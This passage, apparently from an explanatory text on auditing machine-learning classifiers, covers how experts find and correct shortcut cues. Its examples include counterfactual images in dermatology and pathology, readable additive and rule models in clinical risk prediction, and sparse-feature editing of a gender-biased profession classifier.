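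When auditors can read only a few explanations, they shouldn't choose them at random. Ribeiro and colleagues score each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its weights over all explanations. They then repeatedly add the case whose explanation contributes the most importance from features not yet covered. Suppose that 90 explanations mark only the lesion and three also mark a tag. Six explanations chosen at random have an 82% chance of including none with a tag, whereas this procedure would include one early on. In the newsgroup experiment, workers chose the better classifier more often when the researchers had selected the posts this way. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the procedure for text and left images to later research. With images, auditors can instead take a few examples from each group of similar heatmaps.

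A heatmap that marks the suspected cue still needs confirmation, because sound models produce such heatmaps too. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a check that also works for images. It compares how often the model predicts the label associated with the cue when the cue is present but that label is wrong, and when the cue is absent. Suppose that a skin-lesion classifier predicts malignancy for 9 of 20 benign lesions with a tag (45%), but only 20 of 200 benign lesions without one (10%). A difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance (z = 4.4). The tagged lesions might still differ in some other way, for example because staff tag the ones that look dangerous. To rule that out, or if the collection has no tagged benign lesions, the auditors can paste a tag onto photographs of untagged ones, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

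## Judging altered images that change the model's answer

Pasting a tag onto a photograph tests a cue that somebody already suspects. Researchers can run the same kind of test on patients, and *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) cites an experiment that compared a skin-cancer classifier's answers before and after somebody marked the skin with surgical ink. To find cues that nobody suspects, auditors can train a second network, called a generator, to change the model's answer by altering an image as little as possible. Experts then describe how the altered image, called a counterfactual image, differs from the original.

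The most thorough published audit of this kind is by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The team examined five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it:

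- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the same data as the original.
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the classifier that won a melanoma competition in 2020.

The team extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files. Several other developers declined to share their models, so the team could not audit those. Training the generator requires the classifier's gradients, so auditors need more access than they would to submit new cases and read the outputs. Liu and colleagues thought that more limited access would give auditors most of the benefit.

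### How the generator learns what to change

The generator receives an image and a target score. For example, it might receive a mole that the classifier scores at 0.15 for malignancy, with an instruction to raise the score to 0.85. DeGrave and colleagues trained it to minimise a sum of three terms, roughly

loss = (how artificial the new image looks) + (distance between the classifier's score and the target) + 3 × (error in converting the new image back)

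The first term comes from a separate network, the discriminator, which classifies images as generated or real. The second term ensures that the change affects the classifier. The last term keeps the image recognisable as the same lesion by requiring the generator to recover the original from the altered version, which it can't do if it has replaced the lesion with a different one.

An earlier version of the method used a weight of 100. The team lowered it until they could see the differences between the altered images, and settled on 3 as a compromise. A classifier can change its answer in response to alterations that people cannot perceive, as DeGrave notes, so a dermatologist may learn nothing from the smallest change that works. A lower weight makes the changes visible, but they may also be larger than necessary to change the classifier's answer.

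The team also fixed a flaw that could have produced false alarms. In the earlier version, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same answer from the classifier. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common in those images, whether or not the classifier used it. To demonstrate the problem, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The old version altered the dot, although a classifier trained without dots was unlikely to depend on it. The new version, in which the discriminator compares generated images with real images regardless of the classifier's answer, did not alter the dot.

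This experiment checks that the method does not indicate a shortcut where none exists. The opposite check would be to plant a shortcut in a classifier and see whether the dermatologists found it. None of the five classifiers had a planted defect, so the audit gives no estimate of how often the dermatologists would find one.

Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The team needed ten generators because they audited each classifier on two image collections. One held 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other held 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

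### What the dermatologists did

For each real image, the generator made one version that the classifier labelled benign and another that it labelled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original. Suppose the generator slightly blurs everything it produces. A dermatologist who compared either version with the original photograph would see the blur and might conclude that the classifier responds to it. The two versions are equally blurred, so a dermatologist comparing them with each other would not report blur as a difference.

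The procedure had the following steps:

1. Discard any pair whose two versions do not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold.
2. Have two dermatologists look for visible artefacts, such as marks like water droplets, and discard any image that either of them rejects.
3. Keep a lesion only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, so that every classifier is judged on the same lesions.
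4. Shuffle the pairs and the left and right positions, and hide which classifier each pair came from.
5. Ask two dermatologists, working separately, which version looks more like a melanoma.
6. Ask them to describe every difference in their own words and to record which version has more of it.
7. After the first 100 pairs, group equivalent phrases into a standard list, but let the dermatologists keep adding new ones.
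8. For each classifier, count how often each attribute differed and in which direction.

The audit counted an attribute as pointing towards malignancy if the dermatologists recorded more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign version. If, say, they recorded more hair in the malignant version of 20 pairs and in the benign version of 15, the audit assigned hair no direction.

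After the screening, 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs remained, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so each spent roughly 24 hours on the whole set. This is a lot for a hospital to ask of a specialist, but collecting and labelling images from new patients takes much longer.

Free description has an advantage over the concept scores that Adebayo and colleagues tested, because those scores cover only the concepts on the auditor's list. Hiding the labels also matters, because a dermatologist who knows which version the classifier called malignant may look for signs of malignancy in it. This precaution is more important here because both dermatologists were co-authors of the paper.

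But the screening excluded a lesion for all five classifiers if the generator for any one of them failed on it. The audit could therefore miss a cue that appears mainly in images that are hard to alter convincingly.

### What the five classifiers relied on

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually moved the classifiers' answers towards malignant, which agrees with how dermatologists read dark lesions. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion.

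| Difference between the versions | Usual effect on the answer | What dermatologists make of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A recognised warning sign |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | A recognised warning sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant in clinical photographs | Could be skin tone, shadow or camera exposure |
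| Hair around the lesion | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical photographs | May indicate where on the body the lesion is |
| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May reflect age, body site or sun exposure |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or colour settings |

ModelDerm's exception is less surprising because its developers trained it only on clinical photographs. An auditor could therefore restrict the model to such photographs instead of rejecting it.

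The experts' knowledge matters most in the last column. A generator can show that hair affects the answer, but an expert has to judge whether hair will appear with the same diagnoses at another clinic. DeGrave and colleagues consider the dependence on lighting or colour balance almost certainly undesirable, but are less sure about hair and skin grooves, which might carry some information about the patient. They found no dermatological literature that treats these features of the surrounding skin as common signs of melanoma.

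Counterfactual images can also help sort a model's errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as melanoma partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it too. Scanoma raised another false alarm partly because the skin around the lesion lacked prominent grooves. The second error is more worrying for using the model elsewhere, since it depends on skin outside the lesion.

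How often an attribute appears in the pairs is only a rough guide to how strongly a classifier depends on it. The count also depends on how many lesions the attribute applies to, which changes the generator makes easily, and which changes people notice. A change that greatly affects the score could therefore rank low if it is barely visible.

### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

To check the findings independently, DeGrave and colleagues wanted to change one attribute at a time. No reliable tool could do this for most attributes. Adding an irregular pigment network to a lesion, for example, would probably change its other attributes too. Colour was an exception, because software can shift the tint of a whole image by an exact amount. They shifted all 20,260 dermoscopic images towards a range of tints and recorded how each classifier's score changed.

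As the dermatologists had found, pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. This is good evidence for the method, because the test didn't use the generator and included every image in the collection, not just the 100 that had passed the screening. However, it confirms only the role of pinkness, and the evidence for hair and skin grooves still comes only from the generated pairs.

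The check also showed why the counts are hard to interpret. The dermatologists reported a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs. But when the team shifted the colours, DeepDerm's score changed most, falling by 0.17. If a clinic used a threshold of 0.5, a fall of that size would lower a melanoma's score from 0.60 to 0.43, and the model would misclassify it as benign.

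After the experts have named a cue, an auditor can use this kind of experiment to measure the size of the cue's effect, which determines whether it could reduce accuracy by more than the claim allows. To estimate the loss of accuracy, the auditor would still need to know how much the tint varies at the new clinic and how many lesions have scores near the threshold.

### Similarity to dermatologists and accuracy elsewhere

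The team also measured how well the five classifiers performed on three image collections. Only one, DDI, was certain not to overlap with any classifier's training data. It contains 282 relevant images from Stanford's clinics, and its owners released it only after the team had obtained the classifiers. None of the five performed satisfactorily on DDI.

This result doesn't prove that the questionable cues caused the classifiers to fail on DDI. DDI has more patients with dark skin and more uncommon conditions than the other collections. It also contains lesions that doctors had thought suspicious enough to biopsy, so its cases are probably harder for everyone. DeGrave and colleagues did not ask the dermatologists to predict how each classifier would do on DDI. Since all five classifiers did badly, the study also couldn't test whether the dermatologists would have approved a sound one.

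The dermatologists' answers about which version looked more like a melanoma are more informative about what experts' approval is worth. The team compared their choices with each classifier's using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scanoma had the highest agreement with the dermatologists on both dermoscopic and clinical images, but other classifiers were more accurate. SIIM-ISIC was the most accurate on clinical images, although its training data contained none.

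A dermatologist who looked only at the cues might not have chosen SIIM-ISIC. Pinkness came up more often for it than for any other classifier, and darker surrounding skin affected it most. An auditor who rejected it for those reasons and approved Scanoma for its resemblance to a dermatologist would have chosen the model that was less accurate on clinical photographs. The auditor might still have been right to worry about patients with dark skin, since average accuracy can hide a failure in a smaller group. But the result is a reason not to use similarity to an expert in place of measured performance.

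### Cues that experts cannot name or separate

Dermatologists can report only the differences they notice and can describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have concealed patterns that only the classifiers use. This concern is realistic because networks can do some things with medical images that doctors can't explain. DeGrave and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is hard for eye doctors. Researchers who tried to find out how the classifiers did this could explain only part of their performance with hand-designed features. Investigators found no clear basis for other networks' ability to predict a patient's race from X-rays and other scans.

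Auditors could at least count the pairs in which neither expert noticed a difference. Something in each of those pairs changed the model's answer, so the count would be a lower limit on how often the experts missed the relevant cue. The true number could be higher because, in other pairs, the experts may have noticed a minor change but missed the important one.

Sometimes experts see the change but can't tell what it represents. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion. This could mean that the classifier treats dark skin as a sign of cancer, or that it responds to poor lighting and camera exposure. The generator does not separate the two, so the image pairs could not show which was true. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities troubling, because camera makers have often tuned colours for light skin, and a dependence on exposure could affect dark-skinned patients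 more. An auditor could separate the two explanations by photographing the same patients under different lighting.

The audit also reveals little about unusual images or features that rarely appear in the collection. The team mention patches as an example. A generator learns what images look like from its training images, so if almost none of those contain a patch, it is unlikely to add or remove one. An error review has the same weakness when a shortcut never causes an error in the sample.

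A retrained generator could also alter images differently. When the team retrained one for Scanoma, the benign and malignant versions still differed in the key attributes, such as how dark the lesion was and how many colours it had.

### Looking for unknown signals

Google's researchers have used a related method, StylEx, with a somewhat different aim. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) presents it as a way to generate hypotheses about which visual signals in a set of images are associated with the task. The procedure starts by training a classifier, whereas the dermatology audit examined classifiers built by others. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), writing for Google, describe a review in which experts from several disciplines identify and interpret the visual cues.

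One hope behind this work is to discover signals that experts don't yet know about, but auditors would find such signals hard to judge. If a generator shows that a classifier relies on a feature that no doctor has associated with the disease, the feature could be a discovery or a shortcut. Doctors can't tell which from their training, so auditors need data from other places to see whether the link holds.

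*MiMICRI*, a tool for classifiers of heart images, lets the user replace a chosen part of the heart in one real image with the same part from another, which avoids generating new tissue. If the classifier's answer changes, the user knows that the replaced part was responsible. Two medical experts who tried the tool saw benefits in working with familiar anatomy, but the trial also raised concerns about how far they could generalise from the results and trust them. One possible problem is that a heart assembled from two patients may not resemble any real heart.

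### Pathologists and the slides from elsewhere

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual images to classifiers that analyse microscope images of stained tissue. Its system, MoPaDi, uses a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that learns to turn random noise into images step by step. MoPaDi represents a piece of tissue as a list of 512 numbers, shifts these towards the class the auditor wants, and turns the result back into an image. Larger shifts change the image more, so pathologists can watch the tissue change gradually.

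Three pathologists reviewed series of this kind for several classifiers. For lung cancer, the changes largely matched textbook descriptions. As the classifier's answer moved from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma, glands and mucus appeared, while keratin and other squamous features became less common. The original image was always on the left, and the pathologists selected these features from a prepared checklist. Checklist answers are easier to count than the dermatologists' free descriptions, but less likely to reveal something unexpected.

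Žigutytė and colleagues also tested the classifiers on patients from other collections. The AUCs were as follows.

| What the classifier predicts | Original collection | Other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A DNA-repair marker in bowel cancer | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Type of breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Type of liver cancer | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Every classifier did worse on the new patients, including the lung classifier, which used sensible features. For the bowel, lung and breast cancers, the new slides came from frozen tissue, whereas the training slides came from tissue preserved in formalin and wax. A classifier can use the right structures and still recognise them less reliably when the tissue is prepared differently. Nobody had asked the pathologists to predict these results, so we can't conclude that their predictions would have been wrong. But the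 results show that an expert can find the expected features in a classifier's counterfactual images even when its accuracy falls considerably on new patients.

In the bowel-cancer images, the colours often changed along with the tissue, which revealed differences between the hospitals that had prepared the slides. To find out how much the stain mattered, the team made two hybrid images for each pair. One had the original tissue structure with the altered image's stain, and the other had the altered structure with the original stain. If s is the classifier's raw score, the part of the change due to stain is

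½ × { [ s(original, new stain) − s(original) ] + [ s(altered) − s(altered, old stain) ] }

Suppose the original image scores −4 and the altered image scores 5, a rise of 9. If giving the original the new stain raises its score to −3, and giving the altered image the old stain lowers its score to 3.5, the stain's part of the rise is the average of the two changes, ½ × (1 + 1.5) = 1.25. In the data from 108 patients, the median rise towards a positive answer was 8.9, with a median of 1.1 due to stain and 7.4 due to structure.

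This result measures the size of the suspicious part of a change, which the dermatologists' counts could not do. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the figures as approximate because the stain-transfer software may not separate stain perfectly from structure. The result also covers only the changes that the generator made, and a hospital with a very different stain could shift the score by more.

The team also gave the altered images to three other classifiers, whose scores moved in the intended direction too. This makes it less likely that the changes were meaningless noise that affected only one network. But all three were trained on slides from the same patients as the audited classifier, so they could all have learned the same shortcut from those slides.

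### Whether experts notice unrealistic images

A counterfactual image is useful to an auditor only if it resembles an image the model could be given in practice. Older methods for retinal photographs sometimes made a diseased eye look healthy by covering the damaged spots with unnatural blood vessels, according to Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. A classifier may respond to such vessels, but an auditor learns little about patients from that response.

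Ilanchezian and colleagues combined a diffusion model with a classifier that guides each step towards "healthy" or "diseased". Ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick out the generated picture from a group. They could not distinguish generated retinal photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance with optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sections of the retina. In the study by Žigutytė and colleagues, the pathologists and one trainee judged 300 real and generated images and mistook 41.7% of the generated ones for real.

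Making an altered image more realistic can make it less faithful to the model under audit. An ordinary classifier often guides the image generator poorly, so Ilanchezian and colleagues also used a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes. It guided the generator towards clearer signs of disease but was less accurate. The team kept the second classifier's guidance close in direction to that of the ordinary one, which limits the loss of faithfulness, but some of what an expert sees in these images may still come from the second classifier. This matters more for an audit than for teaching students and patients, the main uses the team propose.

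Experts can also overlook unrealistic details in an image. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that removes pigment from patches of skin, and three real photographs. Eight of the nine trainees recognised the generated picture, compared with eight of the 22 experienced dermatologists. However, the trainees wrongly called the real photographs artificial in 12 of 27 judgments. All three leading specialists in vitiligo thought the generated picture was real. After learning that it was artificial, all three pointed out that the hair in the pale patches had kept its colour, whereas in real vitiligo it often turns white.

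The study used only one generated picture, which was not a counterfactual, so it can't show that experience generally makes doctors worse at this. But the specialists knew enough to spot the mistake and didn't use that knowledge until somebody told them the picture was artificial. The dermatology audit screened mainly for visible artefacts such as droplet marks, which a biologically impossible lesion may not have. Auditors should therefore ask the experts separately whether each version could be a photograph of a real patient, and set aside any pair in which either version could not.

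## Inspecting and editing what the model has learned

Explanations and altered images only let auditors infer what a model relies on. Auditors can read some models directly because the developers built them from parts a person can understand. An expert can inspect the parts and remove any that should not affect the answer.

### Models made of curves

A generalised additive model makes its prediction by adding up separate contributions, one for each variable. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version in which some pairs of variables also contribute jointly:

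g(expected answer) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here b is a constant, each f_j is a curve for one variable, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair. When the answer is a probability p, g converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The auditor sees each f_j as a graph, with the variable's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the risk on the vertical axis.

These graphs are the model itself, so they are faithful and complete. That satisfies two of the four premises behind an expert's approval. The other two still have to hold, namely that the expert is right about which relations are stable and that new patients resemble the old ones.

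Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on 9,847 pneumonia patients, using 46 variables to predict who would die. The model had 56 graphs. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data the readable model was at least as accurate as the alternatives they tried.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

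The data came from a project in the mid-1990s to identify low-risk pneumonia patients, so that doctors could treat them at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team showed this rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals probably admitted most patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

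Anyone might question a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia. But explaining the rule, and seeing why it was dangerous, required knowing how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, which was not among the model's variables. If doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose the care that had kept them alive, and the relation between asthma and death would change.

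External validation might not have revealed this, because the rule would have predicted deaths correctly at another hospital that also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. The model needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

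The project's neural networks had probably learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other similar patterns they had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care.

In the additive model, an expert can correct the asthma term by hand. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.4. The total is −2.6, a risk of 6.9%. Deleting the asthma term brings the risk back to 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to 14%.

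In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The original project had missed both effects. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients in that range, because staff had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

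The paper doesn't report how well the edited model predicts deaths. Correcting the asthma term would probably make predictions on the hospital's data worse, since the pattern is real in that data. A fair test would need asthmatic patients whom doctors had treated less intensively, and Caruana points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

Deleting a term also differs from retraining without the variable. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining changes the graphs of correlated variables. If the developers removed asthma and retrained, chronic lung disease or wheezing might take over part of its effect, and the expert would have to read every graph again. That is feasible with 56 graphs, but the same paper's model of hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues instead examined the top six for each of three patients.

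### Clinicians who rank the model's rules

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019; published in *PNAS* in 2020) turned this kind of review into a standard procedure. The team used records of 24,508 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital to predict deaths in hospital. An algorithm called RuleFit grew many small decision trees and converted them into rules, such as "older than 75, with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10". It then weighted the rules, setting most weights to zero, which left 126 rules.

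Fifteen clinicians saw each rule as a description of a group of patients, next to a description of all the patients. They rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale, from much lower to much higher, without seeing the true death rate. The 126 ratings took them 41 minutes on average. Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules by death rate and by the clinicians' average rating, and measured disagreement as the difference between the two ranks.

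The rules with the greatest disagreement exposed two problems in the data. One concerned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The database gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube because staff could not assess them. Clinicians read a low score as a sign of grave illness, but only 19% of these patients died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who scored below 8.

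The other problem concerned an oxygen measurement. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the training dataset used the average, 332.6, in its place. Two rules selected patients with values above a cut-off slightly higher than this average, which excluded everyone whose value was missing. Most of the patients with a real measurement were intubated, so the model was using the measurement to detect breathing tubes. Among patients with values above 337, 13% of the intubated ones died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians had rated the groups selected by the two rules as low-risk because high values indicate healthy lungs.

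Some disagreements came from the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 who were otherwise stable, and underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. The researchers could not tell who was wrong from the size of a disagreement, so they had to investigate.

The method then refits the weights c_k of the rules with a penalty for disagreement. One version minimises

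(prediction error) + λ × Σ_k ( |disagreement_k| / spread_k ) × |c_k|

The spread is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so a rule they reject unanimously gets a larger penalty than one they disagree about. The constant λ sets how much weight the clinicians' ratings get relative to the data.

A made-up example with three rules shows how this works. Suppose 11% of all patients die and each unit of penalty moves every weight 0.15 closer to zero, which is roughly what happens if the rules are unrelated to one another.

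| | Over 80 but stable | High oxygen value | High urea nitrogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate in the data | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Rank in the data (1 = safest) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clinicians' rank | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread of the ratings | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Penalty | 2 / 1.0 = 2 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 1.0 = 1 |
| Weight before | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
| Weight after | 0 | 0 | +0.65 |

The refit drops the oxygen rule, which was an artefact of missing values. It also drops the age rule, which the clinicians wrongly doubted, and weakens the correct rule about urea nitrogen. The formula treats faults in the data and errors by the clinicians the same way, so it improves the model only if the clinicians are right more often than the rules they dispute.

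### Results on changed populations

Gennatas and colleagues trained a model on patients from 2001 to 2008 and tested it on three sets of records from the same hospital. The first set contained held-out patients from the same data, and deleting disputed rules lowered the AUC on it. The second contained the same patients after the database's managers had recoded many of the values, and the third contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. Deleting the most disputed rules raised the AUC on both of these sets, but it fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules remained.

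With 6,400 training cases, models limited to the less disputed rules had a significantly higher AUC on the later version of the database than models that could use all 126 rules (p = 0.001). Their performance also levelled off at about 400 training patients instead of 800. The p-value comes from repeated subsamples of one hospital's records, so it is weak evidence of how the method would do at another hospital.

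Choosing λ is a harder problem for an audit. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if developers tune it on enough data from the same source as the training sample, the best value will be zero, which means ignoring the clinicians. To set λ properly, developers need labelled data from a changed population, which auditors often do not have.

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure in children's intensive care. Their model predicts whether staff will successfully remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. Twenty-five nurses, doctors and respiratory therapists rated its 46 rules. The researchers trained the model in one unit and tested it in another, which was in the same academic health system but treated more injuries.

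| | Held-out patients, same unit | Other unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Most disputed rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| Three most disputed rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |

The improvement of 0.007 in the other unit is statistically significant (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013), but Digitale and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter clinically. They also compared seven expert-adjusted models on the same external data and had no other dataset for confirming the best one.

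Most of the gain came from deleting a single rule. In the training data, none of the cases it described led to successful removal of the breathing tube, but the experts thought such patients had unusually good chances. In the other unit, 40% of such cases succeeded, so the experts were right to distrust the rule's figure of zero. However, Digitale and colleagues suspect that some experts misunderstood the rule's description. It covered patients 12 hours after intubation, when most children are not ready to breathe on their own, and the experts may have assumed that staff were about to remove the tube.

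Such reviews get longer as models grow. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive-care warning system that starts with 3,198 rules and has 389 after automatic filtering. Each expert would need about two hours to rate those 389 rules at the pace of the Boston study's clinicians.

### Concept bottleneck models

Curves and rules suit tables of measurements better than images, because no single pixel has a medical meaning. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, then compute the answer from those predictions alone. A model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays might first estimate the size of any bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, then combine the two estimates into a grade. A radiologist can check how the second stage weighs each concept, and can correct a wrong estimate to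 see how the grade changes.

The paper tested such models on knee arthritis and on identifying bird species, and found them about as accurate as ordinary networks. It also reports that they can be more robust to covariate shift. However, developers need concept labels for the training data, and experts have to decide in advance which concepts matter.

The bottleneck also doesn't explain how the first stage scores each concept. If the bone spur detector responds to a hospital tag, the radiologist sees a high score for bone spurs and a sensible grade based on it, with no sign that the tag affected either. Auditors would therefore need to test each concept detector for shortcuts, as they would test an ordinary classifier.

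### Switching off features in a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to find readable parts in a network that nobody had designed to be readable. Single units of a network are rarely interpretable. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x at some point in the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

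x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Each v_i is the fixed direction for one feature, f_i is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Most of the f_i are zero for any one input. ε is what the dictionary does not capture. TCAV also uses directions, but an auditor must name the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces features that people label afterwards.

The test case was a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues built it on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. Testing it on held-out biographies from the same source could not show whether it used gender or profession, and reviewing its errors would not have shown this either.

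Their procedure, which they call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, by approximating what would happen if its strength were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features, by reading the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is off, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
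3. Switch off the features judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the original data.

The first step left 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If the classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) about 50% of the time.

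| | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns determine each classifier's accuracy on typical biographies (male professors and female nurses) and on atypical ones. If these accuracies are a and b, then a + b = 2 × (first column) and a − b = 2 × (second column) − 100%. The original classifier was correct on 99.3% of typical biographies and 24.5% of atypical ones. After SHIFT, the figures were 92.5% and 84.5%.

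A developer who had only the original kind of data would therefore have seen accuracy fall from about 99% to 92% and might have undone the edit. Further training on the original data raised accuracy to 95.1% on typical people and 91.1% on atypical people.

With further training, SHIFT did as well overall as training on balanced data, but was about three points less accurate on the worst group. Developers who have labelled balanced data can retrain on it without needing anyone to read features, so SHIFT is useful when no such data exist.

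Human judgment of the features also compared well with a method that used the balanced labels. Marks and colleagues switched off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The resulting classifier was also right 88.5% of the time overall, but only 62.9% in its worst group. Switching off 55 ordinary units of the network, chosen the same way, gave only 75.5% accuracy overall. A version of the concept bottleneck reached 83.3%, but its answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time, so restricting a classifier to named concepts did not remove all the information about gender.

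The demonstration was easier than a real audit in one respect. The people who judged the features had chosen gender as the unwanted signal, so they knew what to look for. An auditor might not recognise a feature that responds to one hospital's style of writing. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still explains SHIFT with the example of gender and professions.

A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, trains a language model on a new task while removing directions in its activations that represent unwanted concepts. The aim is for the model to learn the task without relying on those concepts. An expert still has to recognise the unwanted concepts, and can remove only those that the model represents in an identifiable direction.

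### Incomplete dictionaries and wrong labels

Researchers disagree about whether sparse features are complete enough for this work. In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained, the features failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Even so, leaving out the uncaptured part of the network's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model's performance on a subject-verb agreement task.

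Fewer than 100 features and error terms often explained most of the model's performance on such tasks. But for one kind of sentence, the researchers chose a set small enough to label by hand, and its 86 parts accounted for only 21% of the performance. An auditor who read only those parts would have missed most of what the model was doing.

A feature's label can also be wrong. People name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but it may respond weakly to something else in thousands of other texts. Crowd workers rated sparse features as much easier to interpret than single units, which shows that people could find a pattern in the examples, but not that the pattern held everywhere. Marks and colleagues partly answer this objection, because switching off the features they had labelled as irrelevant changed the classifier in the intended way.

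Removing a feature may also fail because, as Pahde and colleagues note, several units can encode the same concept, so switching off one of them may have little effect. They add that a single direction can mix several concepts. In a melanoma classifier, the direction for a suspicious colour pattern may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, so an edit aimed at skin tone could damage the model's ability to recognise melanoma. Their procedure therefore ends by retesting the model after each correction. On four medical datasets, they report that it reduced the models' reliance on both planted and naturally occurring artefacts.

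In the profession experiment, further training did not make the edited classifier rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted every training label. Its answers matched gender 54.0% of the time before this training and 52.0% after. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and a short list of features.

### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

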